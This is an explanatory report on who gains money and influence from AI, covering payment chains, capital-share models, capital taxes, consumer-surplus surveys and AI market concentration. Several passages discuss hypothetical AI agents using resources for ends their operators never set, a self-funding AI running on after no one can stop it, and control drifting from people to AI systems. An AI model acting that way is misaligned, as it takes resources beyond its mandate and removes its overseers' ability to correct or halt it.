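# Who gains money and influence from AI: people or the AI systems themselves

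## What counts as a gain, and who could receive it

AI systems already write software, answer customers and place orders, and they may come to do much of the work that people are now paid to do. The resulting wealth and political power could go to the systems' owners, their users or, on some accounts, the systems themselves. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which. Some of their disagreement is about facts and forecasts, but much of it arises because they mean different things by "gain".

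Much of the dispute concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act in the world, for example by buying, selling or signing up for services. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, emphasize that these systems work over long time horizons with little direct human oversight. An agent that works alone for a week has more opportunity to gain something for itself than a system that waits for a person's approval at every step.

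### Four kinds of gain

Income is money received over a period, as wages, fees, interest or profit. Title is legal ownership of an asset. Control is the actual power to decide what an asset is used for, whoever holds title to it. Influence is power over other people's decisions, such as how they vote, which laws they pass, and what they buy and believe.

In ordinary life the four tend to go together. A shopkeeper who owns the shop takes the profit, decides what to sell and may have some influence with a local councillor. But a person can have some of the four without the others, and people sometimes arrange this on purpose. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, plans to do so when it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes a class of stock through which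 a trust, run by trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A single share of another class will give a company formed by the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither class carries any economic rights, such as a share of the profits. A third class, which goes mainly to business partners, has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares and almost no vote. This arrangement separates control from income among people and involves no AI system.

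### The possible recipients

Developers are the companies that train and sell AI models, and their investors and staff gain or lose with them. Developers' suppliers include chip makers, cloud companies that rent out data centres, and the power companies that keep those centres running. Users are the people and firms that use AI without owning the model. People who neither own nor use AI may gain through taxes or cheaper goods, and may lose if an agent takes over their work. The last group is the AI systems themselves, though whether they should count as possible recipients is disputed.

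One party can fill several of these roles. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported. A payroll clerk may use a chatbot at work, hold chip shares through a pension fund, and lose the job to an AI agent next year. This report therefore uses "owner" broadly, to mean any person or organisation with a legal claim on the profits of AI, whether through shares, chips, data centres or a deployed agent.

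Economists measure part of this with the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives its historical range in the developed world as 20 to 40 percent. The measure is useful but coarse, since it groups a chip maker's shareholders with landlords. It also doesn't count AI systems as earners. If an AI agent made a fortune, statisticians would record the money as its owner's return on capital.

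### A task for 100 dollars

Suppose a small firm pays 100 dollars for an AI agent to put a year of its accounts in order. The money goes to the agent's operator, a bookkeeping company that runs the service on a model it rents from a developer. The operator pays the developer 40 dollars and keeps 60 for staff, other costs and profit.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. At the same proportions, the developer would spend 6 of its 40 dollars on the computing that serves this customer and 7.60 on partners and marketing, leaving 26.40. The 6 dollars go to a cloud company. Suppose it pays 3 to the chip maker and 1 to the power company.

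| Recipient | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agent | $100.00 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| Developer of the model | $40.00 | $13.60 | $26.40 |
| Sales partners and marketing | $7.60 | – | $7.60 |
| Cloud company | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Chip maker | $3.00 | – | $3.00 |
| Power company | $1.00 | – | $1.00 |
| The AI agent | $0 | – | $0 |

Only the developer's proportions come from a company's accounts. The rest are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

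The developer still has large costs to pay out of its 26.40. Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use at 5.93 billion dollars or more, against revenue of 16.29 billion, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the developer in the example would send roughly another 14.60 to the cloud and chip companies before paying its staff. Anthropic made an operating loss over those six months, according to the Hindustan Times, while its valuation rose steeply. Its investors therefore gained through title, because their claims on the company became worth more.

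The customer also gains, though the table leaves this out. Suppose the firm would have paid up to 150 dollars to have its accounts done but paid only 100. The remaining 50 dollars is its consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what the buyer did pay. National income does not include consumer surplus, but it can be the largest gain. If rival operators force the price down to 60 dollars and nothing else changes, 40 dollars moves from the operator to the customer for the same work by the agent. The customer's surplus rises to 90 dollars, and the operator keeps 20 dollars instead of 60.

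A buyer's surplus may also depend on the buyer's own software. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for the people they represented. A bookkeeper who used to do the job for 140 dollars has lost that fee, but does not appear in the chain of payments.

### What a positive share for the agent would take

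The agent did the work, but its share is zero because each payment ends in an account that belongs to a person or a company. Giving agents money of their own to handle would not by itself make that share positive. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One lets the other have it in return for payment in a currency made for agents, then spends that payment on other requests from its user. This assistant has earned, held and spent money, but all of the benefit goes to its user.

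For an AI to gain money, some of the spending would have to serve an end that neither the operator nor the user had set. Economists use the term "agency rent" for what an agent gets beyond the cost of its work because its principal, the party it acts for, cannot fully observe or direct it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI whose makers designed it to seek out funding and pay its own server costs, so that it can run indefinitely. This is a useful test case because the server bill could be seen as a cost to the owner or as income to the AI.

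Conventional economics treats humans as agents and machines as objects, as Korinek (2018) explains in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*. What humans absorb counts as consumption and what machines absorb counts as investment, so the server bill can only be somebody's cost. Korinek, an economist, proposes treating the two alike. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the Darden School of Business' summary of his work, explains that he regards both humans and intelligent machines as goal-oriented entities that absorb scarce resources in order to survive. On that view, the server bill starts to look like the machine's own consumption, comparable to a person's groceries.

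But the symmetry is not enough to settle the question. A guide dog pursues goals and needs food, yet the food is still the owner's expense. A wage is a better comparison because it is both a cost to the employer and income to the worker. It counts as the worker's income because the worker decides how to spend it, and may spend it on things that do not benefit the employer.

The same test applies to money spent on computing. If the operator buys computing to get the accounts done, it is a cost. It is still a cost if the agent has a budget and chooses by itself to rent a second server to finish sooner, because the purpose is still the operator's. But if the agent keeps the server running after the job is over, for an end that the operator never set and would refuse if asked, the AI system has received something, even though the account is in the operator's name and the operator pays the bill.

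The self-funding AI is harder to classify. As long as its designer profits from it and can switch it off, its server costs are the designer's costs. If the designer dies or can no longer stop it, the system may keep earning money and paying for its servers without any person getting anything in return. Calling those payments a cost then seems forced, because it is hard to name anyone who bears it.

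In practice the purpose may be hard to establish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an AI needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, since it cannot run without computing power. If they are right, an agent that accumulates computing power for its owner and one that does so for some other end will make the same purchases, at least for a while, and a bank statement will not show which is which. Nor would it show whether the AI is conscious or better off for having the money, since an AI can have income in this sense without enjoying anything.

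### Title and control

Under current US law, the agent could not own the money in any case. As the lawyer Hoppe (2026) writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, "AI can manage assets but cannot own them." Owning property requires legal personhood, the status that also lets an entity make contracts and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and corporations have this status, but AI systems do not, as Hoppe explains in the Mondaq version of the essay. Courts and regulators must therefore attribute whatever an agent does to some person or company.

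Hoppe's essay is a practitioner's summary and has no legal authority, but the relevant official sources agree with it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused copyright registration for a picture whose only listed author was a machine, and remarked in passing that machines do not have property. The court used the remark to interpret one statute and did not rule on ownership in general. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have been more direct, enacting laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, which rules out a status like a corporation's as well as one like a human being's. An AI without an owner also could not simply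 set up its own company, because existing rules require legal persons to oversee a corporation, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out. Several scholars propose changing these rules.

Someone can control money without owning it. A fund manager may decide where a billion dollars goes, though the claim on the assets belongs to the savers. The manager often also casts the votes that come with the shares, which adds some influence over how other companies behave. Hoppe likens AI systems that pay invoices and rebalance portfolios to financial managers, except that the systems lack a manager's legal status. An AI agent therefore has no fee of its own, as a manager would, but nobody can sue it either, whereas savers can sue a manager who cheats them.

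The savers' power to take their money back limits the manager's control. They can use that power only if they notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to object, and have somewhere else to put the money. The same holds for the owner of an agent. A firm that reads its agent's proposals and rejects some of them has both title and control. If after five years nobody at the firm can follow the agent's reasoning, and every competitor relies on a similar agent, the firm still has title and could in principle switch the agent off, but it has stopped making the decisions. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that with inherited wealth, the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". Arbel and colleagues would write the division between title and control into law, with a new type of company that humans own and AIs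 run.

### Four views

There are four competing views of the outcome. The first is that the owners of AI capital will gain most, because once machines can fully replace labour, nearly all income will go to their owners unless governments tax it away. The second is that users and the wider public will gain most, because competition will turn the value of AI into low prices and consumer surplus. The third is that people will keep legal ownership while control passes to AI systems. Some writers call this process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden seizure of power. The fourth is that AI systems will, or should, own property themselves.

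## The view that owners of AI capital will gain most

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell, now head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel work out who would own the wealth if machines could do nearly all the work. They conclude that, unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Full automation here means that machines able to make every good and service, or a close substitute, are plentiful. People might still work, and might even earn high wages. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen, and their argument does not depend on who profits from AI today.

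### Why the rich do not already own everything

The essay replies to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and they earn more on what they save. For example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them between 1980 and 2010. Piketty's explanation was that big funds can hire better managers and have more investments to choose from.

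Trammell and Patel accept this but deny that it made incomes ever more unequal in the past. Concentrated ownership of an asset has a large effect on incomes only if the asset earns a large part of national income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, for example, but this hardly increases inequality. Piketty's argument therefore requires capital's share of national income to rise as the rich accumulate, and historically it has shown no such trend. As capital accumulates, each additional unit earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Workers become more valuable because each of them has more tools to use. Saving by the rich therefore raised wages and lowered the return on capital.

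Most of the evidence suggests that capital does not easily replace labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this for the US economy. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And if machines could already multiply without workers, each advance in technology should have made growth permanently faster, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

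Piketty's own evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century. Capital was scarcer there than before or since, and its share of income dipped even though scarcity should have raised it. Heavy regulation of capital could explain the dip. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

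### What full automation would change

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. A standard production function shows why the number matters:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If competition makes firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, the capital share is aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]. In the table, a is 0.4, L is 1 and K grows from 1 to 100.

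| Elasticity | Capital | Output | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.56 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.66 | 0.01 | 1.64 | under 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.48 | 2.36 | 1.12 | 68% |
| 2 | 100 | 21.16 | 18.40 | 2.76 | 87% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn almost no income from it. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of desert oases who dig so many new wells that water becomes nearly worthless. At an elasticity of 2, the owners' income grows 46-fold and their share of total income rises from 40% to about 87%.

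Wages rise in both cases, and by the end they are higher in the case where machines easily replace workers, because a 13% share of a very large output is more than a 99% share of a small one. So the view that owners of AI capital will gain most does not by itself imply that workers become poorer.

The authors expect full automation to push the elasticity well above 1, because a robot that can do everything a worker does needs no worker to operate it. Robots could also build more robots. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed economic models of this scenario and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share. But agreement among models does not show that production will be fully automated. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that in a sense nothing is fully automated yet, because people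 still do much of the work earlier in each supply chain. When that work is included, capital's share in American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50%.

### Who owns the capital at the start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give a US figure of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every American held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

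Rich and poor Americans hold very different mixes of assets. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually a home or part of one, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares give a better claim on the output of an automated economy, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%.

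Even people who own shares may miss the fastest growth. Private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology and other intangibles. Outsiders find these hard to assess, and a firm that describes its technology in public may help rivals copy it. Large investors can investigate privately, so they will pay more for such a firm than the public would. The authors expect intangibles to keep gaining importance, which by itself would continue the trend. But AI could reverse it by making intangibles easier to value or small savings easier to pool, and they leave open which effect will be stronger.

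Trammell sounded less worried in the June interview. He told Patel that private firms still make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. AI might also make it cheaper for companies to meet the disclosure rules. Anthropic's October filing fits his forecast. But when a company lists, the public buys at that day's price, and the gains from earlier years have already gone to the founders, early employees and private funds.

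### Saving, patience and inheritance

Suppose two people each own $1 million of capital that earns 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return and the other reinvests 50%, so their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first has $74.4 million and the second has $11.5 million. The first has about 6.5 times as much, only because they saved more. After a century they have 42 times as much. If the bigger saver earned 12% instead of 10%, from investments open only to the rich, they would have nearly 15 times as much after 50 years.

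Such differences exist today, but other forces limit them. Returns fall as capital accumulates, people without an inheritance can work their way up, new entrepreneurs overtake old fortunes, and heirs squander what they receive. Trammell and Patel think automation would remove all of these limits except the last. The entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody owns and can bequeath. An heir who spent the family fortune could never earn it back, so families would have reason to put their wealth in trusts that keep heirs from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would grow too. American law requires foundations to pay out 5% a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if capital earned several times as much.

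The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they have plenty of labour that imported equipment can make more productive. If labour stopped mattering, a country's income would depend on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only around 5% of the world's income.

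Who gains most also depends on attitudes to risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for investing that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Someone who follows it takes enough risk for their wealth to grow quickly, but not so much that they go broke. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly this way would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

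Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who also took part in Patel's interview, doubted that people would keep accumulating capital for its own sake. He said the rich have usually wanted admiration too, and have spent their money on things like libraries. Trammell replied that some people already never feel they have enough capital, but they have not taken over the economy because they die and their children or foundations spend the money.

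The argument requires only a few such people, but the process may take a very long time. At the growth rates in the example, a patient saver who began with a thousandth of everyone else's combined wealth would take about 185 years to match it. Few fortunes have gone that long without a war, an expropriation or a change in the tax law. If capital instead earned 100% a year and the two savings rates stayed the same, it would take about 29 years.

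### How far labour's share would fall

The economist Brian Albrecht replied to the essay with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI could raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but argues that it would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for workers or if capital grew without limit.

He overstates the effect of perfect substitutes when he says they would make labour worthless however much capital there was. In the production function above, perfect substitution means r equals 1 and output is 0.4K + 0.6L. The wage then stays at 0.6, and labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing. Both of his routes therefore depend on capital growing without end.

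Albrecht has stronger doubts about endless accumulation. People add to the capital stock only as long as the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3% to 5% a year. Depreciation on AI hardware could be 30%, mainly because each new generation makes the last one obsolete. Even with the lower figure for waiting, endless accumulation would require capital to keep earning more than 33% a year, however much of it there was.

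In the example with an elasticity of 2, the outcome depends heavily on how fast capital depreciates. The return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16%, but never below it. Ordinary equipment depreciates by perhaps 10% a year. If people also require 3% for waiting, they need a return of 13%. The return always stays above that, so they keep accumulating capital forever and the capital share approaches 100%. At 30% depreciation they need 33%, and accumulation stops once the capital stock has doubled, with the capital share at about 48%. These figures are not a forecast, because more productive machines would raise the 16% floor, but they show that easy substitution alone does not take labour's share to zero.

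However, obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than this arithmetic suggests. An old chip loses value because a new one does more for the same money, so an investor who loses money on an old chip also gets more computing for the next dollar. The stock of computing power can therefore grow very fast even as each chip becomes nearly worthless. But its owners do not necessarily gain from that growth. Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. He added that this may be changing, because Nvidia's H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out.

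In *Dos Capital*, Zvi thinks that Albrecht misses the point of the essay, which assumes that machines have already replaced labour. The essay does assume this, but Albrecht is mainly interested in the decades before that happens, when most people would still live on wages.

Labour could also keep its share if people went on wanting things because other people made them. Ben Thompson, for instance, hopes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that communities will form around the work of human writers. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough. In his model, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human performances at most 1. Labour's share still rises towards 100% as machines multiply, because once people have enough machine-made goods, doubling them again adds almost no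 satisfaction, while a concert still adds some.

He nonetheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend all their money on singers, but they came to want cars and telephones instead. Time also limits demand for human performers, since people who spend an evening at a concert give up machine-made entertainment that may be far better. And some uses of capital may never lose their appeal. For example, a philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would always have a use for more capital.

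These analogies are meant to predict something nobody has measured. Imas complained to Patel that economists lack data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in a service. Trammell's "central prediction" was that human performers would get a negligible share, but he added that things could go either way.

### Who would pay a capital tax

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which most countries would have to adopt together. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, so investors would build the next ones wherever taxes were lowest. Suppose two countries started with equal capital and investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes. If capital earned 5% a year, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. At 100% a year, it would take less than a year. Other countries can pressure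 a tax haven today because its economy is small, but a haven growing that fast might soon be too powerful to pressure.

Albrecht objects that worldwide agreement would stop investors from moving their capital but could not make them save. If savers insist on a 3% return after tax, a tax makes them save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages.

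In the earlier example with 30% depreciation, capital settles at 1.99 and wages at 0.70 before any tax. If every government takes half of the return left after depreciation, that return must be 6% for savers to keep 3%. Capital then shrinks to 1.44 and wages fall to 0.65. Workers lose 0.051 and the tax raises only 0.043, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

This objection weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income. When labour earns almost nothing, workers have little in wages to lose, and the main drawback of the tax is slower growth. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend on saving, but they think limiting inequality is worth it. Zvi adds that the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. He also suggests that the two sides have different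 concerns, since Albrecht seems to care about how much workers have, while the essay is about inequality.

Other economists, including Tom Holden and Basil Halperin, argued for taxing consumption instead. Halperin discussed his exchange with Trammell on the podcast Justified Posteriors. A flat consumption tax takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later, so it does not discourage saving and largely avoids Albrecht's objection. In a note added to the essay in January, Trammell agreed that such a tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would be efficient in an economy that runs on capital alone. But he pointed out that it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

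In the saving example, the saver has 6.5 times as much wealth as the spender after 50 years but spends only 1.3 times as much, about 744,000 dollars a year against 573,000. For the first 43 years the saver spends less. A tax on spending would treat the two almost alike, even as the saver came to own most of the capital. That may be acceptable if the aim is a decent standard of living for everyone, but it does little to address concerns about who runs the companies.

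Taxes on land and other natural resources would neither slow growth nor drive investors abroad, but they could not raise more than those resources earn. The authors also favour taxing large inheritances. Around half of what people leave is money they meant to spend but died before using, so taxing it would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. Zvi replies that with such technology the rich might not die at all.

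### What to give people, and who would control it

By June, Trammell was treating the choice of tax and the use of the revenue as separate questions. He told Patel that a government could tax consumption, then use the revenue to buy shares and hand them out. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) addresses the second question and compares the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the work people do, and here it includes robots.

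| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | The owners, within laws and taxes that voters can influence |
| Universal basic services | Free services, including food and housing | The same, unless a state fund pays for them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, or public services that the dividends pay for | The state, as a shareholder |
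| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | Citizens, if their shares carry votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that they can direct, shut down or destroy | Citizens, directly |

A state fund keeps its dividends and votes when a company moves abroad, but a government that relies on taxes may lose the power to collect them. The order in the table is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that votes all its shares together might give citizens more say than millions of small holdings would.

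Shares also differ in the votes they carry. If a universal basic capital scheme gave citizens ordinary shares under the structure in Anthropic's filing, they would own part of the company and have a claim on its profits, but the founders' company could still outvote all of them on general matters.

Trammell and Ho disagree with those who say a basic income could not last once the state no longer needs its citizens' work. They note that rich countries already support many people whose labour the market does not value highly, above all the elderly. Still, they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy. An extreme example of such a guarantee is kill switches that would let citizens turn off some of the machines, much as workers today can go on strike. They acknowledge that putting these switches in critical infrastructure could be very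 dangerous.

People who wanted control could also get it by using a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho see three reasons the state might still hand out capital instead of cash. Many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widely held capital might protect everyone from domination by a few owners, including people who would not have bought any. A large public fund could also make investments closed to small savers.

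One reason to want more than one scheme is that some would help people sooner than others. Imas told Patel that universal basic capital would do little for someone who needs money within six months. Cash support could begin sooner, but Imas feared that people would then depend on whoever held office. He also said that under universal basic capital the government would have to guess which companies to put in people's portfolios. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic's shares became worthless and a robotics firm took over the market.

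### What the argument assumes about property

The argument depends on AI systems remaining property and owning nothing themselves, and on the law continuing to protect their owners' claims. Zvi lists human ownership of capital and lasting respect for private property among the essay's unstated assumptions. Kill switches would give people some physical power over machines, but the other schemes depend on someone honouring a promise or a legal right.

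Suppose the law let an AI system own a third fortune of 1 million dollars, which also earned 10%, and the system reinvested everything. After 50 years it would have 117 million dollars, against 74.4 million for the patient human. It would have no heirs to squander the money and might never die. The argument that patient families would eventually own nearly everything would then apply to patient machines instead. Patel similarly suggested in the interview that competition might favour AI agents, or firms that use them, whose appetite for resources has no limit.

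The production function gives the share of income that goes to capital, but who receives that income depends on the law, so the function cannot be used to predict which of these outcomes to expect. Whether property law would survive such a change is a separate dispute. Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, thought it odd to imagine machines of such ability still being under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

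## The view that users and the wider public will gain most

People who expect users and the wider public to gain most accept that a few companies and their investors will own the leading models. But they think competition will push the price of using a model down towards what it costs to run, because a company can own a very capable model and still earn little from it if its rivals' models are nearly as good. Most of the value would then reach buyers.

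### How the gains would reach buyers

In the bookkeeping example, the operator charged 100 dollars and paid 40 of it to the model's developer, which spent only 6 on computing for the job. Suppose several developers sell models that do the job equally well. One cuts its price to 30 dollars to win the operator's business, another offers 20, and the cuts continue until the price is a little above 6. If rival operators pass the saving on, the customer pays about 66 dollars, and its consumer surplus rises from 50 dollars to about 84.

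Rivals smaller than the leader can also keep prices down. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Any cloud company can then sell access to the same model without paying to train it. For jobs that an open-weight model does well, this makes it hard for anyone to charge much more than the running cost.

Past technologies give the view some support. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the 20th century. But an average over many technologies is a weak guide to any one of them. Even at 3%, innovators would capture $300 billion if AI produced benefits worth $10 trillion.

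### What people would want for giving up AI

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to measure the surplus directly. In March 2026 they asked about 2,000 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between 1 and 500 dollars. The researchers used the share who refused each sum to draw a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of 124.50 dollars per user per month. With 115 million adult users, that comes to 172 billion dollars a year. The same calculation from their July 2025 survey had given 116 billion.

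The latest figure, for July 2026, is 183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* on the project's website. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the increase since March came from new users.

These sums are much larger than what the companies earn from consumers. Collis compared a surplus of 97 billion dollars in 2024 with about 7 billion in US revenue, and concluded that consumers received around 93% of the gains. The 2026 paper's revenue figure for 2025, 14.2 billion dollars, is a forecast of worldwide consumer spending and leaves out sales to businesses. Anthropic alone took in more than that from all its customers in the first half of 2026. The surveys also leave out what businesses gain, so they don't measure how the total value of AI is split between sellers and buyers.

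The gains are also very uneven. Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about 11.50 dollars. If everyone valued it at that amount, the annual total would be about 16 billion dollars instead of 172 billion. But 12% of users refused even 500 dollars. Counted at 500 each, they account for about 60 dollars of the 124.50 average, or roughly half of the measured gain. Their true share could be higher, because this calculation leaves out any value above 500 dollars.

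People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their survey answers may differ from what they do when they face a real choice. Both are reasons to treat the total with caution. The researchers acknowledge the second problem but expect it to affect all their surveys alike, which would make the growth in the total more reliable than the total itself.

Respondents were valuing the loss of every AI tool at once. They used 2.6 products each on average, and there was no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who would want 124.50 dollars to go without any chatbot might want almost nothing to go without one of them, and a seller competing with the others can charge only for what its own product adds.

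### Whether one company could take the market

A buyer with only one possible seller would lose this protection. In 2023, before much of the recent competition, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

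Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the two firms' shares of the total Q. Training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so two developers who each train a model together pay the training cost twice, when one of them could have supplied everybody. If they then compete until the price equals the running cost, neither recovers what it spent on training. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its prices.

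Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs don't make AI a natural monopoly, because they are high in absolute terms but small compared with the market that training opens. They estimate that GPT-4 cost roughly 100 million dollars to train and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost nearer 1 billion. Running ChatGPT may cost around 5 billion dollars a year, and they expected OpenAI's 2025 revenue to exceed 13 billion. A market of that size has room for several companies that each spend 1 billion dollars on training.

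A company willing to trail the leaders can also spend far less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost 125 million in two years. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over 5 million dollars, and V3 performed far better than GPT-4, the world's best model in 2023. Critics pointed out that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that once the research exists, others can use it.

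Late entrants also benefit because each further improvement in a model takes many times more computing than the last, a relation researchers call a power law. If a model's error rate is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would have an error rate only 12% higher. But a small difference in average error may still decide who wins the most valuable work. A law firm, for example, may pay a great deal for a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

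The other argument for monopoly was that more users give a company more conversations to train on, which improves the model and attracts more users, as happened with social media. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Engineers can create these problems without any users. User data could become important again if models had to learn practical trades, for example by directing an electrician over video, but they see little evidence so far that a lack of it will limit progress.

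They add that customers have different tastes. Some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, so no single product would suit the whole market. This is a good argument against monopoly, but it gives little reason to expect low prices, because a customer who strongly prefers one model will keep paying for it after a rival becomes cheaper.

### How far prices have fallen

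In the first half of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a customer sends) for its model o3. In August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model. Goldstein and Salib treat this eightfold cut as evidence of fierce competition.

However, the cost of a job depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each one. Models like these write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers usually pay for that text. A model that costs an eighth as much per token saves the customer nothing if it uses eight times as many tokens. The price of last year's level of ability can therefore fall steeply while the cost of running the newest model at full effort rises. Customers whose needs stay the same gain a lot from the falling price, but those who must always have the best model, perhaps because competitors do, may pay more.

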